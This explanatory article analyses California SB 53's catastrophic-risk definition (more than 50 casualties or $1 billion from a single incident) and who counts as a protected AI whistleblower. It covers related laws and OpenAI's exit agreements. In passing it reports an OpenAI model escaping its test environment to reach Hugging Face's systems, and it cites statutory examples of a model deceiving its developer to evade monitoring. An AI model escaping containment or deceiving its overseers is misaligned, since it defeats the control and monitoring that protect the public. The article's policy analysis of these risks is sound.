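# Catastrophic-risk thresholds in AI whistleblower protection laws

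## Whistleblower protection and the gap for dangers that break no law

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation includes firing, demoting, suing or otherwise penalizing a worker for making a report. A report that meets all of a law's conditions is a protected disclosure, and retaliation for it is illegal. Most of these laws are violation-based, meaning they protect workers who report conduct they believe breaks a law or rule. Fewer are danger-based and protect warnings about a danger to the public whether or not anyone has broken a law.

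An advanced AI model can be dangerous without being illegal. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which protects some workers at companies that build these models when they warn of a danger, even if no law has been broken. The danger must meet a severity threshold, which means that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Illinois has adopted the same threshold. Bills in Congress and some older state laws use lower thresholds or none. People still disagree about whether such a high threshold helps when a company should hold back a model but doesn't, and an employee has to decide whether to object.

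### How a retaliation claim works

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, explains that a worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and ask for money or the old job back. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates many of these complaints. To find that an employer broke the law, OSHA must determine that the worker engaged in legally protected activity, that the employer knew or suspected this, that the employer then took an adverse action against the worker, and that the protected activity caused that action. Adverse actions include dismissal and less obvious measures such as blacklisting.

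Most of the argument about AI whistleblower laws concerns which reports are protected. Protection depends on who made the report, what it was about, who received it and what the worker believed at the time. The worker need not be right. California's general statute, for instance, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not defeat the claim. A severity threshold limits protection to reports of sufficiently large dangers, so the worker also needs reasonable grounds for believing that the danger is that large.

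Causation is hard to prove in many claims because employers seldom write down that they fired someone for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a disputed case. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether that is true. Some laws address this problem by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. Under SB 53, the worker must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The employer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

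### The American patchwork

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in the private sector. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers government workers, though the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that it excludes political appointees and some others. For private-sector workers, Congress has legislated one industry or subject at a time, often after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Separate statutes cover railroad workers and workers who process and transport food. OSHA enforces the retaliation rules of more than 20 federal laws, according to its *Whistleblower Protection* page.

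Some of these federal laws already protect reports of dangerous conditions that break no rule, but none specifically addresses AI. An engineer at an AI company can use securities law if the company misleads its investors, or workplace safety law if the building is hazardous. Neither covers a report that a model might help a stranger make a weapon. Several bills now before Congress would create a federal rule for AI workers.

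State statutes fill part of the gap. Most protect only reports of legal violations, but New York and Illinois also protect warnings about dangers to public health or safety. In many states, a fired worker can also sue under the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, if the firing violated a clearly established "public policy". Firing someone over a warning that served public safety will often qualify. But LawAI points out that the result depends so much on the particular court and facts that even a lawyer may be unable to predict it. This uncertainty seriously weakens a rule meant to encourage people to come forward. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor-law blog OnLabor, adds that a wrongful termination claim helps only after the firing, whereas a worker deciding whether to speak wants to know that they won't be fired.

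### California's general law and where it stops

Most of the companies that develop the most capable models have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is the main existing protection for their staff. It applies to employees in every industry (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). An employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section also bars company policies that prevent such reports and protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per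 violation, on top of other remedies.

All of these protections depend on a violation of law or regulation. LawAI illustrates the gap with a company whose internal tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to manufacture a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests takes the results to the government. Section 1102.5 would protect the same employee for reporting unpaid overtime, but it does not cover this report unless the release broke some law or regulation. If it broke none, the company may fire the employee without breaching the section. The clause on refusals has the same limit, so it would not have protected the employee for declining to work on the release either.

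Trade secret law widens the gap. A company could plausibly treat its test results as trade secrets, and section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee with the bioweapon results has no violation to report, so this immunity does not apply either.

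Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real, recent incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had foreseen this and told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Part of the difficulty is that a useful warning comes before the harm, when the law may not yet have been broken.

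LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one well-placed employee, and might shield the publication of details that help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A severity threshold is one way to keep protection narrow. Another is to protect a wider range of warnings but only when they go to a secure government office, which LawAI suggests if trade secrets are the worry. The second approach seems to answer the objection more directly, because the damage from a leaked secret depends on who receives it and hardly on how severe the reported danger is.

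### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

These gaps drew little attention from lawmakers until May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on the nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff. Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, wrote that the terms barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

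Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, left without signing. Gantt puts the equity at stake at about $1.7 million, and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

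OpenAI backed down within days of the first report. On May 23 it told former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also removing the clauses from future exit papers and releasing most former staff from them, unless the promise was mutual. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that he had not known about the equity provision and should have. Documents leaked to Vox soon afterwards suggested otherwise. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms.

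Publicity caused this retreat, but the law that had allowed the agreements did not change. American courts generally let adults sign away rights unless the contract offends an important public policy. A court might refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people with financial obligations would want to test this in court. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI doubts that such wording covers an agreement with one individual.

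On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, because the companies knew much about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share that knowledge. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

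The signers asked companies, not legislators, for four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and they should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should also support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets suitably protected, and not retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. None of these commitments sets a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. The signers referred throughout to "risk-related concerns", and their list of risks ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction.

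OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and has a rule against agreements that obstruct reports to it. Under violation-based law, people worried about AI safety found their strongest legal basis for a complaint in a rule written to protect investors. On August 1, 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Grassley (2024) also cited a *Washington Post* report in which employees described the company hurrying through safety testing of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. At the time, no AI statute required OpenAI to follow its own safety protocols.

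### Frameworks, pause thresholds and SB 53

Protocols of this sort are now usually part of a frontier AI framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. A typical framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how the company will test for them, and lists the safeguards it will apply if a test finds them. For some capabilities, the developer sets a pause threshold, at which it says it will stop training or withhold release until the safeguards are in place. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon until it has shown that its safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them.

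If a company has promised to pause at a risk threshold, the employees who run the tests are likely to know first when it is about to break that promise, and they may be the only people outside management who know. Yet in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk and still "not violate any existing laws". They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports on a broader range of activities than violations of law. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more contentious AI safety bill.

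Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act does not set the thresholds itself or require a pause when a model reaches one. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that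 causes injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. A frontier developer also may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or use a policy or contract to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The severity threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

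## What counts as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53

SB 53 added section 1107 to the Labor Code, and that section defines catastrophic risk. A danger has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's work on a model, which includes developing, storing, using or deploying it.
- That work would "materially contribute" to the harm.
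- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage or loss would exceed $1 billion.
- All of the harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

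Three exclusions then remove some risks that would otherwise qualify.

The enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) contains this definition twice, with one difference. The version in the Business and Professions Code governs what companies must publish and report, and it covers only frontier models, which are those above the 10^26 threshold. The version in the Labor Code governs whistleblowing and covers any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The company must still be a frontier developer, but its employees can be protected for warning about a model below the 10^26 threshold, even though the Act's publishing duties do not cover that model.

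### A foreseeable and material risk

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and a fact is material if it matters enough to affect a decision, but neither definition gives a percentage. A one-in-ten chance of a mass-casualty attack would surely be material. A one-in-a-thousand chance is harder to classify. Aircraft engineers design against far smaller chances of a crash, which suggests that it could be material, but if every remote chance counted, the word "material" would not rule out any risk.

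Critics on both sides object to this vagueness. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed an earlier version of the bill in a letter quoted in the California Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). It argued that the definition left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", and that a company might be investigated for what its model could enable, even if the model had done nothing. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI argues that employees can seldom work out how much harm an AI risk would cause, because such risks are new and probabilistic, and it expects that doubt to keep them quiet. Both are right that the wording is vague, but employees have more to lose from it. Misjudging what is material may leave an employee with no job and no claim, whereas a company may lose one retaliation case. The law reduces this problem but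 doesn't remove it, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is material.

The definition covers a broad list of activities. "Storage" includes guarding a dangerous model so poorly that someone could steal it, and "use" includes running a model only for the company's own staff. The definition doesn't require a release, so an employee can give a protected warning while a pause would still prevent the harm.

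The phrase "materially contribute" also favors the employee. If someone carries out an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, the developer's decision to deploy the model need only have played a significant part in the deaths, even though the attacker is the main cause.

### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but many summaries give it as 50 deaths. Even careful sources misstate it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, quotes the definition correctly but summarizes it as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", leaving out injuries. LawAI writes "fifty deaths" in its executive summary. Johnson (2025), in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a piece for the news site CalMatters, includes injuries but puts the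 number at "50 or more people".

The error could keep an employee from reporting a risk even though the law protects them. For example, a model might help an attacker release a nerve agent that would probably kill five people and put 60 in intensive care. That easily meets the casualty threshold, but an employee who had read only the summaries would think it fell far short.

The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would count as 55 toward the Act's casualty threshold. The Act does not define "serious injury", so there is some doubt about whether lasting psychological harm or an illness that takes years to appear would qualify.

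To meet the property threshold, damage or loss must exceed $1 billion. SB 53's Business and Professions Code chapter defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would include data and software. The Labor Code chapter does not repeat that definition, though a court would probably read both chapters the same way. Section 1107.2 excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a model destroys a bank's records, the destruction counts, but the fall in the bank's share price does not. Without this exclusion, almost any embarrassing incident at a very large listed company could meet the threshold within a day by lowering its share price.

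### What the model has to do

A large enough disaster qualifies only if the model behaves in one of the listed ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces this requirement to the "marginal risk" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended in their report for the governor. Under that approach, lawmakers focus on dangers beyond those that older technology, such as search engines, already poses. In the committee's example, a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest known pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new one.

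The weapons category covers "expert-level" help to a human attacker, so a model that only repeats textbook chemistry would not qualify.

The Act covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the same condition applies to murder, assault, extortion and theft. This category is narrower than the committee's reasoning suggests. The committee describes a model that writes malware and finds exploitable weaknesses in other people's systems, work that once took a skilled computer scientist. A model can do both for a person who directs every step, but this category would not cover that case.

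Because a model cannot commit a crime, the test is whether its conduct would be one of these crimes if a human had done the same thing. This seems to leave out most accidents. For example, a model running a chemical plant unsupervised might release a toxic gas by mistake and kill 200 people. A human operator who did the same would usually be guilty of manslaughter at most, and manslaughter is not on the list. Unless the model had also evaded someone's control, a warning about that plant would not concern a catastrophic risk, even though the legislature's findings name "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic danger.

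Evading control, which requires no crime, is the broadest and least defined category, since the Act does not explain what control consists of or how far a model must escape it. The Chamber of Progress called such risks "highly abstract", an objection that is weaker now that an OpenAI model has broken out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. On any ordinary reading, that model was evading its developer's control. An employee who foresaw the incident would still have struggled to meet the harm threshold, which requires reasonable grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

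### The exclusions

The most important exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A company could therefore rely on a library book that contains the information, but not on a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. Much of the science behind biological weapons is in published papers. In a dispute over a bioweapon warning, the company's lawyers would probably argue first that every fact in the model's answer was already in a journal. The employee would reply that a tailored plan, with help whenever a step fails, is not substantially similar to facts scattered across a hundred papers. The committee's comparison with search engines supports the employee, but the text of the law does not settle the question.

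Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully use a model in combat, the resulting deaths do not count toward a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments.

The last exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

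### The added test of a "specific and substantial danger"

Section 1107.1 protects an employee's warning about a catastrophic risk only if the warning concerns a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from that risk. This is based on FindLaw's copy of the section as it stood on January 1, 2026.

The effect is clearest for financial harm. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without supervision would pose a catastrophic risk under section 1107, because theft is a listed crime and the loss exceeds $1 billion. It is much less clearly a danger to public health or safety. The $1 billion figure therefore matters mainly for the reporting and publishing rules, and may do little to protect whistleblowers unless the property damage also puts people at risk, as the destruction of a power grid would. The Act directs courts to interpret it liberally, so an employee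 could argue that "safety" includes the safety of people's savings, but relying on that argument could put their career at risk.

"Specific" probably means that the employee must identify a particular model and a particular way it could do harm. A general belief that the company is moving too fast would not be enough. "Substantial" is harder to interpret. A danger to more than 50 people is already large, so the word would be redundant if it referred only to size. To avoid that redundancy, a court might read it as a requirement of likelihood, so that a risk could be material but still too unlikely to be a substantial danger.

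The drafting history helps a little. The July 8, 2025 version of the bill protected reports that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk", with no further test. The longer phrase was in the text by September 5. In a statement the committee printed that month, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, still described the protection in the shorter form. Perhaps he thought the added words changed nothing, or perhaps nobody had updated the statement.

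The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the added test, calling its terms "inherently subjective". They wanted a clear rule and preferred California's existing violation-based approach. A well-prepared employee should be able to meet the test in most mass-casualty cases, but it gives the company a second point to contest, besides whether the risk was catastrophic.

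### Dangers close to the edge

LawAI points out that, under the Act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small for a warning to the government. That is true if no one else is hurt, but the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so two serious injuries on top of the deaths would bring the total to 51, which is over the threshold.

Real forecasts also come as ranges, which helps the employee. Suppose testers believe that releasing a model would most likely lead to an attack with 40 casualties, with a one-in-ten chance of 80. The average is 44 (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80), which is below the threshold. But the definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm to more than 50 people, and a one-in-ten chance of 80 casualties may well be one. An employee who reports only a best guess could lose protection that reporting the full range would have secured.

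Such arguments do not help when the model's conduct is not on the list. LawAI gives the example of a model that, after a little jailbreaking, provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI thought a warning about this model would probably have no protection under an early 2025 draft, and the final text leads to the same result. Conventional explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A human plants the bomb, so the murders do not happen without human oversight. An employee might argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, but the user evaded the developer's safeguards, and the model is doing what the user wants. The warning would fall outside the definition even if the bomb could kill thousands of people in a full stadium.

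A cyberattack directed by a human also falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. If a criminal group uses a model to shut down the hospitals of an entire state, and its members choose the targets and approve each step, the model is not acting without meaningful human oversight. The word "meaningful" leaves some room for interpretation, since a person who types one instruction and then leaves the model to run has directed the attack in some sense but has hardly supervised it. As models work for longer on their own, more attacks will look like this, and the definition may cover more of them without any change in the law. This is difficult for employees to judge because they have to give a warning before any attack happens, when nobody knows how closely the attacker will supervise the model.

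Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion piece by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, states the casualty threshold correctly and calls the standard "prohibitively high". Their examples of what it misses are biased hiring algorithms, the energy costs of data centers and damage to children's mental health. Changing the threshold would not bring any of these under the law, because none involves the listed kinds of conduct.

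### The single-incident rule and expected harm

All of the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI observes that if a model could cause hundreds of deaths in separate ways and at different times, the danger might not count as a catastrophic risk.

A worked example shows how far this rule can depart from the amount of harm at stake. Suppose a company plans to deploy a model that would help ten unconnected people carry out ten separate nerve-agent attacks, each certain to kill exactly 40 people and injure nobody else. A second company's model carries a 1% chance of helping with one attack, which would kill 60. The expected number of deaths is the probability of each attack multiplied by the number it would kill, added up over all the attacks:

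- First company: 10 × 1 × 40 = 400 expected deaths.
- Second company: 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 expected deaths.

The first company's plan is more than 600 times as deadly, but it falls outside the definition because no single attack harms more than 50 people. The second company's plan may fall within it, depending on whether a 1% chance is material and, under the added test, whether it amounts to a substantial danger. The definition depends on the worst single incident that has a material chance of happening, not on the total harm across incidents.

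An employee at the first company would find it difficult to argue that the deployment is the single incident, even though that one decision leads to all 400 deaths. Under the law's wording, the incident must involve the model "doing" one of the listed things, and the model does them ten times, for ten different people.

The first case is unlikely to arise in such a pure form. A company that knew its product was certain to kill 400 people would be breaking other laws, and an employee could report those violations instead. A model able to help kill 40 people could also, in most cases, help kill 60. Still, the example shows the difference between the size of a single disaster and the total harm expected, which are easy to confuse when setting a severity threshold. Total expected harm does not justify singling out sudden large disasters, though a legislature may have other good reasons to do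 so.

The Act does not define "incident". A pandemic that spreads for a year from one release of a pathogen should count as a single incident, because all the deaths arise from that release. If a model escapes its developer's control and attacks 30 hospitals over a month, it is less clear whether that is one incident, as the employee would argue, or 30, as the company would.

### How the numbers changed

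SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". Its final text defined this mainly as mass casualties, without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage. An early draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dated March 27, used "critical risk" instead and set the thresholds at more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. By July 8 the term was "catastrophic risk" and several conditions had changed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The casualty threshold was still more than 100 then, but it had fallen to 50 by September 2, according to the California Assembly floor analysis of that day's text.

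| | March 27, 2025 draft | July 8, 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value |
| Link to the harm | Developer's activity "will result in" it | Activity materially contributes | Activity materially contributes |
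| Grouping of harm | No rule | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Most serious crimes, including reckless and grossly negligent ones, with limited human intervention | Extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
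| Exclusions | None | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software |
| Danger an employee may report | A critical risk | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |

The March and July drafts each listed four kinds of model conduct, with cyberattacks as a separate category. The final text has three because it merged cyberattacks with the other unsupervised crimes. As a result, it no longer covers the attack on the state's hospitals, which the July draft would have covered because it included any cyberattack that a model "assisted". The ten nerve-agent attacks would also have been more likely to qualify under the July draft, at least if one group had planned them all, because a "scheme, or course of conduct" could join several attacks together. At 40 deaths each, they would together have passed the old threshold of 100.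 The deletion of those words would give a court a reason to read "single incident" strictly.

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the narrower definitions and new exclusions as responses to opponents' concerns. Its list of changes omits the lower casualty figure, which broadened the definition. Halving that figure helps only employees whose warnings concern a danger to between 51 and 100 people, and a danger that could plausibly harm 60 people but not 110 is fairly rare. Dropping human-directed cyberattacks, by contrast, removed a whole class of misuse at every scale. On balance, the final definition probably protects fewer warnings than the July draft, despite the lower casualty figure.

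### Copies in other states, and the prospects for revision

Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same numbers, single-incident rule, kinds of conduct and exclusions, as well as the added test of a specific and substantial danger. However, the Illinois definition refers to frontier models throughout, so a whistleblower's warning about a frontier developer's smaller model can qualify in California but not under SB 315.

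Connecticut also adopted the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion, in a law that took effect on October 1, 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) keeps the single-incident rule but leaves out evading control. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) contrasts this omission with the laws of California and New York. Under Connecticut's law, a model that evades control creates a catastrophic risk only if it goes on to commit one of the listed crimes, carry out a cyberattack or help with a weapon. Unlike California, Connecticut defines a cyberattack. The attacker must gain unauthorized access and also impair the integrity or availability of data or systems, so an intrusion that only copies secrets does not count. Connecticut's exclusion for public information is also wider than California's. It applies if the information is available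 from any source other than "the foundation model", which seems to let a company rely on the information being available from a rival's chatbot.

The text of section 1107 that FindLaw lists as current on January 1, 2026 matches the text the legislature passed. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the Act requires no one to reconsider the threshold's figures of 50 people and $1 billion or its single-incident requirement.

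The Act does not task any agency with explaining what "material" or "single incident" means. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of covered employees' reports, which may show what kinds of danger employees believe qualify. A binding interpretation would most likely have to come from a court, in a suit by an employee who has already suffered retaliation.

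## Which workers are protected and how sure they must be

Under SB 53, only a covered employee can make a protected disclosure about a catastrophic risk. Other employees are protected only by section 1102.5, which covers reports that the company broke SB 53 or another law. Contractors and outside evaluators generally have neither protection. A covered employee must have reasonable grounds for the disclosure, a stricter test than the one for using the company's anonymous reporting channel.

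### The four critical safety incidents

The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the Labor Code, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company, and this causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
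- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of these events can be small. A loss of control counts if it injures one person, and a theft of weights counts if it causes any loss of property. An employee whose job is to stop a model from injuring a single person is therefore a covered employee. But a warning that such an injury is likely is protected only if the danger is also a catastrophic risk or the company has broken a law. LawAI criticizes this mismatch because protecting early warnings about critical safety incidents, even warnings made inside the company, could help prevent those incidents.

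The list of incidents determines whose job qualifies for protection, and a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. Some critics have mistaken the list for a limit on what employees may report. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that three of the four incidents "require that injury or death has already occurred" and concluded that the law mostly protects people who speak after the harm. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, similarly objected that a concern should be worth reporting even if it doesn't end in such an event. When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener whether the law protects reports made before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", which is correct for catastrophic risks.

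### Broad and narrow readings

The Act does not specify how direct an employee's responsibility must be. LawAI describes a broad reading that covers anyone with any responsibility for information security, since their work in some sense addresses the risk that an intruder will steal the weights. That could be a substantial share of a company's staff. This reading depends on the words "loss of property", which appear in the Labor Code's list but not in the Business and Professions Code's list of incidents that companies must report. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the Act probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it expects a court may have to decide.

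An employee who tests whether the company's model can help someone make a pathogen qualifies on both readings, because their whole job is to assess the risk of a catastrophe.

A security engineer qualifies on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. Excluding an engineer who guards the model weights is hard to reconcile with the Act, because the first incident it lists is a security failure. An engineer who looks after staff laptops has a weaker case, although an attacker might well start with a laptop.

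A training engineer, who runs the computations that produce the model, probably does not qualify under either reading unless the job includes safety work. An engineer who trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons is addressing the risk, but one who only makes training run faster is not, even if that engineer is the first to notice in the logs that the model is deceiving its monitors. Protection depends on what employees are responsible for rather than what they know, so two engineers who read the same alarming result could have different rights.

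An outside red-teamer, whom the company pays to attack the model and find its weaknesses, does not qualify on either reading because the Act protects only employees. This omission is large because, as LawAI notes, AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. SB 53 itself has disclosure rules for this practice. A large developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

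Some contractors may legally count as employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers certain contractors, and LawAI sees a possible argument for those who work full-time for one company on long contracts. California's Labor Code generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI company would struggle to prove this about contractors who test its models, though the Code has many exceptions. The argument is much weaker for someone employed by a separate evaluation firm. Ganz and Koch warn that a nondisclosure agreement can stop such a firm from taking its concerns to the developer's board, a regulator or the public, even if mass harm is imminent.

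According to LawAI, the Labor Code governs only employment under California law, so a safety researcher in an AI company's London office would normally have no claim. Unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, the Act also does not protect a whistleblower's relatives. LawAI considers this gap a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and a company could punish one for what the other reported.

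Employees may not find out which reading their developer has adopted until a dispute begins. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, but it can do so by posting a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notices for new hires and remote staff. Employees can't tell from a posted notice whether it applies to them. The developer can instead give every covered employee a written notice each year, which they must acknowledge. It then has to decide who is covered, and anyone who receives the notice has good evidence that the developer considers them covered.

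### How the bill lost its contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 did not limit protection to workers with particular job duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March draft, describes protection for employees in general. In support of that draft, the bill's sponsors wrote that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" of a serious risk to the public. The Public Press reports that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered advisers as well.

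The July draft protected contractors too, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It also barred developers from using contracts or policies to silence outside organizations that helped with the "assessment, management, or addressing of catastrophic risk". Those organizations and their employees could have taken information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. The final Act instead uses nearly the same phrase to limit which of the developer's own employees may report a danger.

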